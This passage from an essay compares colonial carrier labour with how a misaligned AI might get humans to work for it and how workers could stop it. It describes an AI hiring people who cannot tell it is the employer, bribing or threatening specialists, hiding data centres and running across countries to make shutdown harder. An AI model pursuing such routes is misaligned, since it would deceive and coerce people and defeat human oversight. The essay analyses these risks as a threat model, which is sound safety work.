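Giving away twenty pence is a much smaller commitment than taking a dangerous job. The participants had also agreed to sit through a conversation, whereas most people can leave a chat whenever they like. When the researchers contacted some participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, the researchers detected no effect on donations after four and a half months.

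An AI that needed steady work would therefore have to keep persuading people, or pay them. It could talk to every worker every day, which no district officer could do, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would keep people at a job they disliked. In Northern Rhodesia, volunteers became scarce once men learned what the marches were like. A persuasive recruiter may find the first thousand workers easily but have much more trouble recruiting people who have heard how those workers fared.

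### How the two cases differ

Colonial recruiters could send soldiers into a village at night. A misaligned AI without robots would have nobody of its own to send, so a worker who refused to help it would face less immediate danger than a carrier who refused did. This advantage is limited, because an AI that controlled a great deal of money, or had the backing of a company or a government, could work through existing managers, police and laws. In colonial Africa, too, chiefs, courts and tax collectors did much of the compelling, often for reasons of their own.

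Training makes a larger difference. Almost anyone strong enough could carry a load, so an officer could replace a deserter with someone from the next village. Chip factories depend on people who know how a particular machine goes wrong, and much of this knowledge is not in any manual. Lee thinks if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. These specialists would be very hard to replace if they went on strike. Even among carriers, trained gun porters earned two or three times as much as ordinary ones.

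But specialists are few, which makes them easier to watch, bribe or threaten. Their advantage also may not last. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this kind of unwritten knowledge, because doing so is profitable. If an AI could then talk an unskilled person through repairing a machine, employers could replace that person almost as easily as a carrier.

A strike's effect also depends on how soon the employer runs out of what the strikers supply. In 1873 Wolseley's supplies were gone by the fourth day. Computer chips keep working for years, so a strike in the chip factories would limit an AI's growth without shutting it down. Technicians and power-station workers could stop it much sooner. But while carriers who stopped work mainly hurt the army, power-station workers would also cut off homes and hospitals unless they could cut off the data centres separately.

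Carriers usually knew whom they were working for, and some men, like those at Mumbwa in 1915, could wait to see how their friends fared. People who take jobs online may not have that chance. Mehta and Deshkumar found that workers on RentAHuman had no reliable way to tell whether their employer was a person or a program, and saw only their own task, not its purpose. People cannot refuse to help an AI if they do not know they are helping it, so the safeguard is weaker. Secrecy would also limit what the AI could do. It could hire strangers to collect parcels, but it would be much harder to build and staff a power station without anyone asking who owned it. If anyone found out, the news would spread faster than it could between villages in 1915.

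Carriers could abandon a column, but they had no way to reach the government that had sent it. An AI's chips are in buildings that people guard, clean and repair, and these people can switch the machines off. This is the clearest advantage workers today would have over carriers. An AI could try to remove this advantage by building robots and secret data centres, but according to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, the infrastructure it would need is about the size of the world economy and would be hard to hide.

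Switching an AI off would still require people to recognise the danger and agree to act. A company that earned money from the system might not believe its technicians' warnings, and a government might keep it running for fear of giving a rival an advantage. Software can also run in several countries at once, so people at several data centres might have to shut it down, and some of them might work for an owner who wanted it to continue.
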